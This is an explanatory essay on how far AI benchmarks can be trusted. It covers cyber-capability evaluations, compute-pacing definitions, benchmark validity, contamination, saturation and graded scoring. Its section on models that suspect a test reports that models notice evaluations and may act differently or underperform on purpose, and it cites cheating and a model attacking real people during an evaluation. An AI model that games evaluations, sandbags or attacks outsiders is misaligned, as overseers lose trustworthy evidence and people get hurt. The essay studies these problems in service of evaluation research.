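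Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) reviewed the public evidence and distinguished two skills, both of which an attacker needs. One is finding a flaw in software, and the other is exploit development, which means using a known flaw to do something the software's owner doesn't allow.

For exploit development, Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into a single index, using a modified version of the method described above. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. According to Epoch AI, some people had found the two models equal because they were looking at results from an earlier internal version of Mythos, or at benchmarks on which both models were already close to the maximum score. On one of AISI's simulated networks, the released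 version of Mythos Preview completed the entire attack in three of ten attempts, and no other model had completed it.

The evidence on finding flaws is much less clear, because no benchmark of this skill had enough hard tasks left to separate the best models. Epoch AI instead looked at publicly recorded flaws across 21 notable organizations. The number of serious flaws was 142% above its 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits for using the model, so the companies may have found more flaws mainly because they searched much harder.

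The maintainers of curl, a widely used and heavily audited piece of software, had reportedly already used several AI tools to look for flaws. Mythos found just one more, of low severity, along with four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better than the earlier tools. One program that other tools had already searched is a hard test and a small sample, but the result does show that the rise in recorded flaws can't be read as a measure of the model's skill.

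Epoch AI thinks Mythos helped defenders mainly by raising fewer false alarms and by judging better which flaws were serious. It attributes the drop in false alarms partly to the model's ability to develop exploits, since a working exploit confirms that a suspected flaw is real. Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks, two companies with access, found that the model could combine several minor flaws into a serious attack. This showed them which minor flaws to fix first.

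It is hard to design a purely defensive benchmark. For example, a hospital's security staff would welcome a model that did well on a benchmark that rewards finding software flaws and subtracts points for false alarms. But one of the best ways to get a high score is to learn to build working attacks, so a company that used the benchmark for training would probably be rewarding that skill.

### Narrower tasks

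A benchmark designer can look for tasks that help defenders much more than attackers. Of the benchmarks Epoch AI collected, Microsoft's CTI-REALM is the only one explicitly about defence. In it, a model reads reports on how attackers operate and writes rules for detecting them in a computer system's logs. Attackers could use the same skill to check whether an attack would set off an alarm, but this would help them less than being able to write the attack.

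Similarly, the Center for AI Safety doesn't pursue research that makes models safer only by making them more capable in general, according to its *Research Projects*. Applying this rule requires a way to check each case. Ren and colleagues call for reporting each new safety benchmark's correlation with capability. They found that intuition was a poor guide to which benchmarks would have a high correlation.

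An experiment would be better evidence than a correlation. A developer could take one model, train a copy on the detection tasks, and test both versions on exploit development. If the copy's detection score rose from 50% to 70% while its attack score stayed at 30%, the task would be a good candidate for a public benchmark. If the attack score rose to 45%, the task would not be a good candidate, even if it sounded defensive. Running this on a small model first would take fairly little compute, though a larger model might transfer more from one skill to the other.

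Narrow tasks may also miss the most useful defensive work. Benchmark designers who exclude everything that could help an attacker will also exclude much of what made Mythos valuable to the Glasswing companies.

### The balance between attack and defence

If nobody can have the defensive skill alone, a government could try to measure which side gains more. Suppose testers plant 100 flaws in a simulated network and let a defending team and an attacking team use the same model for a month. A simple score would be

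balance = d − a

where d is the percentage of flaws that the defenders repair in time and a is the percentage that the attackers exploit. With an old model the defenders might repair 40% and the attackers exploit 10%, for a balance of 30 points. With a new one the figures might be 60% and 40%, for a balance of only 20. A benchmark of defence alone would report an improvement of 20 points, even though the defenders are now worse off relative to the attackers.

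A score like this would measure the right thing, but only for the simulated network. In the real world, the result also depends on who has the model, how much they can spend on it, and how quickly people install repairs. Epoch AI concluded that if models like Mythos were widely available, software companies would have to repair flaws much faster to prevent a big increase in successful attacks. Changing a model's score would not make a hospital, for example, update its computers. Many defenders can search the same code in parallel, though, and such a test could include this advantage.

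### Behaviour instead of ability

Ren and colleagues' results give some support to measuring what a model tends to do. Greater capability didn't automatically make models more resistant to jailbreaks, and sycophancy got worse as models improved. A company that wants better scores on these measures has to work on the behaviour itself. By contrast, more capable models mostly scored higher on tests of ethical knowledge, since a model can know what is right without acting on it. Ren and colleagues noticed this difference between knowledge and behaviour but warned against relying on it without measuring each test's correlation with capability.

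In cybersecurity, the behaviour people want is hard to specify. A test can count how often a model refuses to help with an attack, but a request to look for flaws in code may read the same whether it comes from the code's owner or an attacker. Without information about who is asking, a model can only refuse both, which makes it useless for defence, or help both, which is a risk.

### Access instead of capability

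That is the reasoning behind Project Glasswing. Because Anthropic chose who could use Mythos, it didn't have to separate the model's defensive capabilities from its offensive ones. Testing still mattered because it showed that the model was capable enough to justify restricting it, but the tests didn't have to determine whether the capability was good or bad.

This approach is weak because it depends on a lead over everyone else. If Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend, the chosen companies had perhaps that long before an ordinary leading model could do the same, and GPT-5.5 was less than seven months behind. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) attributes the limit to the progress of models that anyone can download. Uren reads a June warning from the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the US, Britain, Canada, Australia and New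 Zealand) as an admission that powerful offensive capabilities can no longer be kept in good hands. Even so, a few months are useful if defenders spend them repairing the most important software.

A model can also become more dangerous after its developer has tested it. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), who include Krier and Wang of the TELOS proposal, describe "non-model gains", improvements in capability that don't come from a better base model. Users may give the model more computing power for each problem, or build better software around it. A model too weak to cross a cyber threshold in March might cross it in September without any new training. This is a reason not to rely on a single test at release, but it also means a developer can reserve the largest computing budgets and the best tools for defenders while everyone else uses a more limited version.

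Access rules help only with capabilities that somebody has thought to test, because a company can't restrict access to an ability it doesn't know its model has. Zvi (2026), in *AI #197*, reported in early December that US agencies and eight companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, were urging a rapid move to quantum-resistant encryption after recent advances in cryptography and cybersecurity. Zvi warned that AI would keep gaining capabilities that people had not considered in advance. Any list of dangerous capabilities will therefore be incomplete.

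### Defining "capabilities activities"

The same difficulty appears when people try to classify AI research instead of AI models. Some advocates of pacing want companies to use less of their computing power for making AI more capable, while leaving them free to use it for safety and for serving customers. Such a rule would have to define which work counts as making AI more capable.

Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, proposed a definition of these activities in November. They wanted restrictions on the covered activities to slow AI progress considerably, companies to be unable to escape the definition by renaming their work, and reasonable experts to mostly agree on how to apply it. Counting everything an AI company does would meet all three criteria. They preferred a narrower definition so that companies could use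 the rest of their computing power to improve safety and could let outsiders use the models, which spreads both power and knowledge of what the models can do.

They didn't try to identify exactly which work makes AI more capable, because they thought the boundaries were too fuzzy. When in doubt, they preferred to count harmless work as capabilities research rather than miss work that does make AI more capable. They also thought it didn't matter how the definition treats work that needs little computing power. That is reasonable for a limit on computing power, but it would leave out writing benchmarks, which needs very little computing power but can influence how a company uses much larger amounts.

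*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes how such a rule might work. A company would log each computing job, including who ran it, on which chips, and with what code and data. AI systems and people would then classify the jobs, the company would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would check them. In the paper's example, pacing reduces the share of a company's computing power used for capabilities research from 66% to 20%. The definition of capabilities research therefore determines how almost half of the company's computing power is used.

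Dean and Larsen count work as capabilities research if it makes AI more capable at all, even if it also improves safety. They concede that it is "hard to give a crisp definition" and that there are many edge cases. Their wording would almost certainly cover training a model on BlueDot's cyber-defence tasks, because a model that gets better at repairing software has become more capable. A country could then fund a defensive benchmark while rationing the training it was meant to encourage. Westover and Sheffield's exemptions for narrow safety work and narrow product development might allow some of this training, but an auditor would have to decide whether cyber defence is narrow enough to qualify.

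Companies would have a strong incentive to influence that decision in their favor, and Dean and Larsen list misclassified work among the loopholes that worry them most. One of their safeguards is to publish descriptions of, say, 30 projects from the exempt category, chosen at random in proportion to the computing power they use. If a tenth of the computing power in that category were going to capabilities research, the chance that none of the 30 projects would be capabilities research is about 0.9³⁰, or 4%. The sample would therefore very probably include a misclassified project, but somebody would still have to recognize it from the company's own description. With further measures, Dean and Larsen think auditors could limit the error to about 6%, even if companies tried hard to get around the rule.

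If the cases prove too hard to judge, Westover and Sheffield suggest dropping one or both of the narrow exemptions. This would make the rule easier to enforce, but it would also restrict more of the work that people want. A limit on perplexity would restrict even more of it. Kaplan notes that pretraining loss can be used to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. A cap on that general strength would hold back vaccine design as well as cyberattacks.

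## Does a score measure the capability it names?

Whether people want to encourage a capability or restrict it, they need a benchmark that measures it. If a vaccine-design benchmark mostly tests how well a model remembers published papers, a government that pays for higher scores will get models that remember papers better. Psychologists developed the idea of construct validity to deal with the same problem in personality tests, because nobody can directly check how conscientious a person is.

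Testing whether a model has an ability requires defining the ability, choosing tasks that represent it, scoring the answers correctly, and claiming no more than the result shows. A mistake in any one of these steps makes the conclusion unreliable.

GSM8K is a simple example. It is meant to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning, using school word problems with short answers, and the score is the percentage of answers that exactly match the reference. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) judge it generally valid as a test of school mathematics, but are less confident that a high score is evidence of logical reasoning in general. A model can also reason correctly and still get the answer wrong through a multiplication error, so they suggest letting it answer with an expression, such as 17 × 24 − 9, which the scoring program then calculates.

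### A review of 445 benchmarks

Bean and colleagues studied how well benchmark designers handle each step. They began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, three on machine learning (2018 to 2024) and three on language processing (2020 to 2024). Of these, 2,189 had "benchmark" and either "LLM" or "language model" in the title or abstract. GPT-4o mini, a language model, removed papers that were clearly off the subject, leaving 522. A team of 29 experts read those and kept the 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark of what language models can do with text or images and reported some models' results.

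One expert answered 21 questions about each paper, and a second sorted the answers into a simplified list of options. Pairs of experts also reviewed 46 of the papers independently. Their agreement was 0.524 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what random answers would produce. If every question had only two possible answers, they would have agreed about 76% of the time. The review's percentages are therefore approximate.

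| Step | What the designers did | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | defined the ability | 78.2% |
| | gave a definition that others contest | 47.8% of those with one |
| Tasks | used complete real-world tasks | under 10% |
| | used only tasks that were easy to obtain | 12.3% |
| | used such tasks for part of the benchmark | 27.0% |
| | drew at least some tasks at random from a defined range | 17.1% |
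| Scoring | relied at least partly on exact matches | 81.3% |
| | used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |
| Claims | gave evidence that the benchmark is valid | 53.4% |
| | compared models with people | 32.4% |

A benchmark can reasonably use a contested term such as "harmless" if its designer picks one meaning and states it, because readers can then object to that choice. A single score for an ability with several parts causes more trouble, because it doesn't show which part failed. In 61.2% of the benchmarks, the ability had several parts. "Agentic" skill, for example, requires an agent to work out what the user wants and to produce output in the right form.

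Tasks that are easy to obtain can be unrepresentative in ways that nobody notices. AIME, an American mathematics exam, doesn't allow calculators, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A model that does well on it may still fail on similar problems with larger numbers.

Designers can also distort a benchmark by choosing tasks according to how particular models do on them. *Benchmarking is Broken* criticizes Humanity's Last Exam for this, because its organizers kept only questions that five chosen models got wrong. The paper gives the example of two models that can each solve half of the tasks in a subject. If the designers keep only the tasks that model A solves and model B fails, A scores 100% and B scores 0%. The exam's filtering keeps it difficult, but puts the five models at a disadvantage against any new model.

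Scoring is harder than it looks, except for simple tasks such as sums. For example, 21.1% of the benchmarks at least partly required answers in a structured format such as JSON, so a model that knows the answer can lose the point for a misplaced bracket. Models also sometimes cheat, and AISI treats its count of cheating attempts as a lower bound because its monitor may miss some.

The review leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, including some that developers use to decide whether a model is dangerous. Also, the 46.6% of papers that offered no evidence of validity may still describe valid benchmarks.

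A second review, *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, examines about 100 publications from 2014 to 2024 that criticize benchmarks, more than half of them from 2023 or later. Researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre wrote it, giving their own views rather than the Commission's. They found repeated reports of weaknesses, even in well-cited benchmarks. They also found that evaluations rely too much on one-time tests of text models, while AI systems increasingly handle images and sound and interact with people and other software.

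The Commission researchers collected only criticism, so their review can't show how common each fault is. The count by Bean and colleagues helps with that. But the review does explain why regulators should care. Beyond Article 51, the EU's AI Act gives benchmarks a role in showing that high-risk systems are accurate, robust and secure. The researchers want benchmarks to meet the same demands for transparency and fairness as the models being tested.

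Bean and colleagues turned their findings into eight recommendations for designers:

- Define the ability precisely, say what the definition leaves out, and measure its parts separately.
- Measure that ability and nothing else, for example by testing separately whether a model can follow the required format.
- Choose tasks that represent the whole range, check their quality, and include reworded versions of the same question.
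- When reusing an older dataset, say so, explain the changes, and compare results on the two versions.
- Prepare for contamination by checking for it and holding some questions back.
- Report the number of questions and the uncertainty in every main score.
- Study the errors to see whether models fail for lack of the ability or for some other reason.
- Explain why the tasks and the metric represent the ability, and why it matters in practice.

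They don't expect every benchmark to follow all eight, and suggest that designers publish the checklist with a reason for each item they skip. A funder such as TELOS could make this a condition of funding. Filling in a checklist costs very little compared with the $5 million that Krier and Wang would spend on each evaluation.

### Differences that could be luck

Suppose that one model scores 80% on a benchmark of 200 independent questions and another scores 84%. A different 200 questions of the same kind would have given slightly different scores. The standard error estimates the typical size of that variation:

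standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the score and n the number of questions. It is 2.8 percentage points for the first model and 2.6 for the second. Since luck can affect both scores, the difference between them is less certain than either:

√(2.8² + 2.6²) ≈ 3.8 points

The 4-point gap is therefore about one standard error. Two equally good models would differ by at least that much about 30% of the time. With the same scores, the benchmark would need roughly 700 questions for the gap to exceed the usual 95% margin of error.

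A tester can do better by giving both models the same questions and comparing their answers question by question. Suppose the models disagree on only 12 of the 200 questions, and the higher-scoring model is right on 10 of those. The gap is still 4 points, but equally good models would split 12 disagreements at least that unevenly only about 4% of the time. If they disagreed on 60 questions and split them 34 to 26, the same gap would be very weak evidence that one model is better. Readers can't tell these two cases apart on a leaderboard that publishes only total scores.

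The calculation also fails if the questions aren't independent. Take a reading test with 40 passages and five questions on each. A model that misunderstands a passage may get all five wrong, so in the worst case the 200 questions contain about as much information as 40.

### Questions the model has already seen

Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. It can happen without dishonesty, because developers train on enormous collections of web text and people post benchmark questions in papers, forums and code repositories. *Benchmarking is Broken* cites an experiment in which researchers hid answers from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects. GPT-4 filled them in correctly 57% of the time, well above chance. GPT-4 is an old model, but Fezzi found that Claude Opus 5.5 could recall the registry numbers of most of the cancer trials, which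 suggests that newer models memorize at least as much.

If a model has memorized a fraction c of the questions and can solve a fraction a of the rest, then

score = c + (1 − c)a

A model that can solve 60% of new questions and has memorized the answers to a quarter of the test will score 70%. It will rank above a model that can solve 68% and has memorized nothing.

The simplest check for contamination is to search the training data for strings of words from the test. Outsiders usually can't do this, because companies rarely publish their training data. The search also misses paraphrases. Bean and colleagues recommend that designers put a canary string, a unique sequence of characters, in the test files. Developers can then filter those files out, and a model that can reproduce the string has probably trained on them. Another check is to write new questions of the same kind and see whether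 scores fall. When researchers did this for GSM8K, scores fell significantly, and Bean and colleagues think contamination is the likely reason.

Designers can also keep the questions secret, but then everyone has to trust whoever holds them. *Benchmarking is Broken* proposes running benchmarks like university entrance exams. Organizers would keep the questions secret, run every model on a sealed computer, and later publish old questions so that outsiders can check them. This is a sensible approach for tests that trigger legal duties, although the paper also promotes PeerBench, a platform its authors are building.

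### Practising for a type of test

Training can raise a model's score on a test even if the model has never seen the test's questions. Pupils who work through past papers learn how examiners phrase questions and which methods usually work. A model can learn the same things about GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school maths problems, if its developer trains it on thousands of newly written problems in the same style. A search of the training data for leaked questions would not detect this.

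If practice raises a model's score on school word problems from 70% to 90%, but its score on equally complicated reasoning about contracts only from 60% to 61%, the full 20-point gain supports a claim that the model now solves school word problems better, but only about one point supports a claim that it reasons better. Practice doesn't make scores misleading when a benchmark covers exactly the task people want done, such as reading retinal scans. It is much more of a problem when a benchmark uses a few tasks to represent a broad ability.

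Researchers across a field can tailor their methods to a popular benchmark without meaning to. Bean and colleagues note that this happens gradually as researchers keep whichever methods raise the score. Luck can also inflate scores. Suppose a team tries 100 versions of a model, all of which would get 80% of new questions right, and keeps the one with the best score on a 200-question test. If the results were independent, the winner would score about 87%. Versions of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so the inflation would be smaller in practice, but the winner's score would still overstate its ability on average.

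This matters for BlueDot's plan to turn evaluations into training environments, where practice is the whole purpose. The team can use held-back test cases to detect a model that has memorized the answers, but not one that has learned only this type of task, because the held-back cases are of the same type. To detect that narrower learning, a funder needs another test of the same ability in a different format, preferably from different designers. Only 35.2% of the papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed compared their benchmark with others that measure something similar.

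### When rankings hold

According to Quanta Magazine, Moritz Hardt thinks benchmarks are fundamentally broken but fixable. He argues that they have driven progress anyway, partly because a benchmark can rank models correctly even when their scores are wrong.

The best-known evidence comes from a new ImageNet test set that Benjamin Recht and colleagues built in 2019, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Existing models' accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower than on the original test set, but their ranking hardly changed. The old benchmark was still reliable for choosing between two methods, but not for estimating how often a system would be wrong, which a hospital would need to know.

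A fault in a benchmark doesn't change the ranking of models if it affects them all about equally. If three models score 90%, 85% and 80%, and each scores about 12 points lower on new questions, the first still ranks highest. The ImageNet models had mostly trained on the same images, so none had much more practice than the others. But developers of language models choose their own training data, and one developer may have trained its model far more for a given test. Two models that scored 90% and 85% might then score 75% and 82% on unfamiliar tasks.

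To remedy this, Hardt, Ricardo Dominguez-Olmedo and Florian Dorner gave each language model the same extra training on the type of task in the test before comparing them. Newer models had scored higher on MMLU and GSM8K than older ones trained with as much computing power, but this advantage largely disappeared after the extra training. The method needs access to the models' parameters, or at least a way to train them further, so outsiders can't easily apply it to the strongest commercial systems.

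People who want to encourage a capability often need only rankings, since a leaderboard rewards whoever is ahead. A capability threshold, however, depends on the score itself. If a rule requires safeguards at 50% and practice has added 12 points to every score, the rule will apply too early for every model, even though the benchmark ranks them correctly.

### What safety benchmarks leave out

Designers of safety benchmarks have the added difficulty of connecting a model's answers to harm in the world. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 170 (81%) test only for risks the designers already knew about, usually with a fixed set of prompts. Another 33 search for new examples of familiar risks, and only two look for entirely unforeseen behaviour.

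Developers can reasonably test for known risks to learn whether a model has reached a particular threshold, but it is a mistake to describe a model that passed as "safe". Yu and colleagues therefore want designers to state which risks a benchmark covers and which it omits, and found that only 34% were explicit about this.

They also object to how the benchmarks count failures. Engineers usually assess a risk by combining how likely a harm is with how severe it would be. Yet 79% of the 210 safety benchmarks rely mainly or entirely on marking each answer as a pass or fail. Only 36 distinguish levels of severity, and only 14 of those justify the levels with earlier research, industry standards or similar grounds.

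Suppose a test contains 50 requests for insults and 50 for help with poisons, all of which a chatbot should refuse. If one chatbot answers four of the insult requests and another answers four of the poison requests, both score 96%, although most people would much rather release the first. To judge the actual risk, a developer would also need to estimate how often users make each kind of request. Yu and colleagues combined failure rates with such estimates and found that systems with similar scores could differ tenfold in implied risk.

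Yu and colleagues describe the underlying problem as a chain of proxies. Designers use a refusal rate to stand for safe behaviour, and readers take safe behaviour to mean less harm. Halving a toxicity score doesn't necessarily halve the harm from toxic text, and a valid score on a useful skill doesn't guarantee the benefit people hoped for.

### Models that suspect a test

A model can score better on a benchmark of what it tends to do if it recognizes the test, just as a person can score better on a test of honesty by knowing they are being tested. The same knowledge wouldn't help a pupil do long division. Scores on tests of dangerous capabilities can also be misleading, because a model that recognizes such a test could deliberately underperform.

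In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026), Britain's AI Security Institute described a decline in how well people can oversee AI agents. The institute found that in 96% of runs in a pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether someone was evaluating it, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its chain of thought.

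The 96% figure implies that AISI had very few runs in which the model never raised the question of whether it was in a test. The test therefore provides little direct evidence of how Mythos 5.2 behaves when the thought doesn't occur to it. The figure doesn't show how often the model decided it was in a test, or whether deciding so changed its behavior. It also comes from a single test, and there is no matching figure for ordinary use.

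cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, separates noticing a test from acting differently because of it. Anthropic had reported a figure of 43% for Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. For this measure, an investigator uses tools that read a model's internal activity, and a judge scores how strongly signs of awareness connect to a choice the model makes. The 43% is the share of transcripts with a score of at least 6 out of 10. It is lower than AISI's 96% partly because it requires more than a passing thought, and the two come from different tests. But cheema complains that Anthropic doesn't say whether awareness makes the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

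A small calculation shows why this matters. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of runs when it suspects a test and in 10% when it doesn't. If it is suspicious in 96% of test runs, the testers will see misbehaviour in

0.96 × 1% + 0.04 × 10% ≈ 1.4%

of them. If it is suspicious in only 5% of real use, the rate there will be about 9.6%, or seven times as high. If suspicion makes no difference to the model, both rates will be the same, however often it is suspicious. Nor can testers solve the problem just by looking at the runs without suspicion. In 500 runs there would be about 20 of these, and a model that misbehaves 10% of the time would still get through all 20 without a failure about 12% of the time.

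Reading a model's written reasoning doesn't identify every run in which the model suspects it is being tested. Anthropic says the earlier Mythos 5 had significant awareness of evaluation that was "not always verbalized". Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that this awareness may be more common than the company believes.

Researchers can instead try to suppress a model's suspicion that it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on Mythos Preview, describes an experiment that weakened internal signals associated with recognizing a test. The model then cooperated more with people trying to misuse it, but deception, power-seeking and attempts to preserve itself changed little. It still misbehaved less than two older Claude models whose signals had not been weakened. The experiment only approximates real use, because altering a model's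 internal activity may affect more than suspicion. Still, it suggests that suspicion affects some behaviours more than others, and a developer could publish a result like this next to each safety score.

Without such evidence, experts can explain the same improvement differently. Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, and newer models behaved better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that they disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from awareness of evaluation.

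Bad behaviour in a test is easier to interpret. During an AISI cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. The researchers recommend that evaluators treat such behaviour as important evidence even when a model says that nothing is real. A model that can wrongly conclude that it is in a test could make the same mistake after release.

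## How long does a benchmark stay useful?

A benchmark can measure exactly the right ability and still become uninformative if the best models all end up with nearly the same score. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a benchmark saturated when nobody can reliably tell the top models apart and their scores are close to the highest the benchmark seems to allow. If only the first condition holds, the paper calls the benchmark stagnated. For example, a hard test on which five models score between 20% and 22% is stagnated rather than saturated, because a better model could still score much higher.

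Developers respond to saturation by switching to other benchmarks. Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, examined 57 model cards for the flagship models of seven companies. Only about a third of a card's results on agent tasks were comparable with those of the company's previous flagship. For the rest, the company had changed the benchmark, its version, the selection of tasks or the software that runs the model. Saturation is only one reason for these changes, which make it hard for outsiders to follow progress toward a target.

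### Measuring saturation

Akhtar and colleagues compare the best model on a benchmark with the fifth best:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / standard error of the difference

saturation index = exp(−R²)

where s₁ and s₅ are the two scores. The index is near 1 when the gap is small compared with the effect of luck, and near 0 when the gap is large. They count 0.7 or more as high saturation. To keep a few enormous benchmarks from dominating the results, they calculate the standard error as if a benchmark with n questions had only √n.

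The saturation index depends heavily on the number of questions used to calculate the standard error. Suppose that on a benchmark of 400 questions the best model scores 90% and the fifth best 86%. Treating the 400 questions as 20 gives a standard error of about 10 points and a high index of 0.86. Using all 400 gives a standard error of 2.3 points and an index of 0.05. When Akhtar and colleagues used the full number of questions on their own data, the order of the benchmarks changed little, but only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same band, out of five. Their comparisons between kinds of benchmark are therefore more reliable than their count of how many are saturated.

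One study examined 14 properties of 60 text benchmarks, drawn mainly from developers' reports and widely cited papers. By its measure, 29 of the 60 were highly saturated. The share was 42.9% among benchmarks less than two years old and 54.5% among those more than five years old. This trend is modest and not statistically significant by itself, but age and the number of questions were the most consistent predictors of saturation in an analysis of all the properties together. The effect of size is partly built into the measure, because its formula gives a larger benchmark a smaller standard error.

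Benchmarks written by experts seemed to last longer than crowdsourced ones of similar age. Asking for free text instead of multiple-choice answers made no clear difference. Multilingual benchmarks looked more durable than English-only ones, mostly because they were 16 months younger on average.

Hiding the test data didn't slow saturation either. This was surprising, because hiding questions is a standard defence against contamination, and Akhtar and colleagues had predicted that public benchmarks would saturate faster. But scores can rise without memorization. Developers can train models on similar questions, and models also get better at the task.

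The evidence for this is thin, though, because only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. If secrecy cut the saturation rate from 50% to 25%, two or more of the four private ones would still be saturated about 26% of the time, so a sample this small could easily miss a large benefit. It is safer to conclude that secrecy isn't enough to prevent saturation than that it has no effect.

### FrontierMath

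FrontierMath is a good example because most of its problems are secret and many took experts hours or days to solve. According to Our World in Data, it has 300 problems in its first three tiers and 50 exceptionally difficult ones in Tier 4. Only 12 are public. A model gets one point for a correct final answer and none otherwise.

When the benchmark launched in 2024, no model scored above 2%. Within months the best score was 25%, the jump that Krier and Wang cite. By the time of GPT-5, models had together solved 57% of the problems at least once. Epoch AI, which built the benchmark, guessed that the models then available would together solve less than 70%, however many attempts they made. That limit applied only to those models, and newer ones soon solved problems that none of them could.

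The clearest example is Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, which went from mostly unsolved to saturated in about nine months. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro solved six of the 48 problems that Epoch AI counts, or 13%. The record later rose to 19%, and then to 31% with GPT-5.2 Pro, a leading model of December 2025. That left 31 problems that no model had solved. On 12 September 2026, the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 reported in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* that GPT-6 Astra had solved the last of them and that Epoch AI had declared the tier saturated.

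Each of the 48 problems had been solved at least once by some model, over many attempts, though one model can't necessarily solve them all in one attempt. Once any model has solved a problem, the next generation of models can usually solve it too, so the number of problems no model has solved is an early indication of how long a benchmark will stay useful.

Tier 4 of FrontierMath appears to have saturated because models became much better at mathematics, and probably not because answers leaked. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has 28 of the Tier 4 problems with their solutions, while Epoch AI withholds the other 20. According to Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*, GPT-5.2 Pro solved 18% of the problems OpenAI could see and 50% of those it couldn't. If OpenAI had trained on the solutions, the model should have scored higher on the problems OpenAI could see.

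### When the scoring runs out before the tasks

Most benchmarks for AI agents record only whether the agent passed each task. Dong and colleagues argue that when tasks seem exhausted, this kind of scoring is often the reason.

A pass or a fail gives very little information. On SWE-bench Verified, the coding benchmark, the top ten agents on 1 September 2026 were within 3.6 percentage points of each other, and no two of them differed significantly. Two years earlier, the range was 19.2 points. The agents had not run out of tasks to solve, since each solved between 76% and 80% of them and the ten together solved 91%. The errors in the tests are also larger than the gaps between agents with neighbouring scores. Other researchers wrote stricter tests, which rejected 17.7% of a typical agent's passing solutions.

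The other problem is that an agent gets no credit for doing better than the pass mark. ALE-Bench consists of 40 programming contests with no perfect answer, in which people and AI models look for the best solution they can find. By contest score, the top ten models fall into three groups that differ by more than chance. Dong and colleagues rescored the same runs as a pass if the model beat the median human contestant and a fail otherwise. The top ten then became a single group, because most of them passed nearly everything.

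Raising the pass mark doesn't solve this, because any single pass mark suits only models of roughly one level of ability. When Dong and colleagues required models to beat the contest winner, the newest models split into two groups, but 89% of the models released before 2026 scored zero on every task.

They propose a graded score instead:

score = G × min(3, max(0, log(J/J₀) / log(J₁/J₀)))

G is 1 if the answer is valid and 0 if it isn't. J is the quantity that matters, such as running time. J₀ is its value at a weak starting point, and J₁ is its value for a strong human solution. An answer no better than the starting point scores 0, one that matches the human solution scores 1, and the maximum score is 3.

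Suppose an agent has to speed up a database search that takes 60 seconds, and an expert got it down to 15. These are the scores for several correct answers:

| Time after the agent's changes | Pass or fail | Graded score |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 0 | 0.5 |
| 15 seconds | 1 | 1 |
| 7.5 seconds | 1 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 seconds | 1 | 3 |

The score is logarithmic, so each halving of the time earns the same credit until the score reaches the maximum. The maximum prevents one task with a weak human solution from dominating the average. On ALE-Bench, the graded score separated the top ten older models into two groups and the top ten newer ones into three.

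In a small experiment on 13 tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0, three models tied when scored by pass or fail. On one task that all three passed every time, Claude Opus 5 typically made the program 10.9 times as fast, while the other two made it 1.3 times as fast. The program's running times were already measured during the test but then discarded.

On MLE-bench, where pass-or-fail scoring still worked, the graded score separated the top models slightly less well. The main evidence comes from ALE-Bench alone, with only 40 tasks. Many tasks also have no quantity to grade. Only 18 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 compare a measured quantity with a threshold, and Dong and colleagues found none in samples of 80 tasks from three other benchmarks.

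Several proposals for wanted capabilities have such quantities. Frazier's catalyst, for example, should capture carbon dioxide 20% more efficiently. Under pass-or-fail scoring, a catalyst that is 60% more efficient would score the same as one that just reaches 20%, though it would be worth far more.

### Time horizons

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, introduced a way to put easy and hard tasks on one scale, based on how long a human expert would need for each. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it is predicted to succeed half the time.

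METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to do most of the tasks, which are mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then gives the same tasks to an AI agent, six times each, and fits a curve to the results:

P(success) = σ(β(log₂ h − log₂ t))

where t is the human time for a task, h is the model's time horizon and β is how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 16 hours and β is 0.6, the model should complete about 77% of four-hour tasks and 23% of 64-hour ones.

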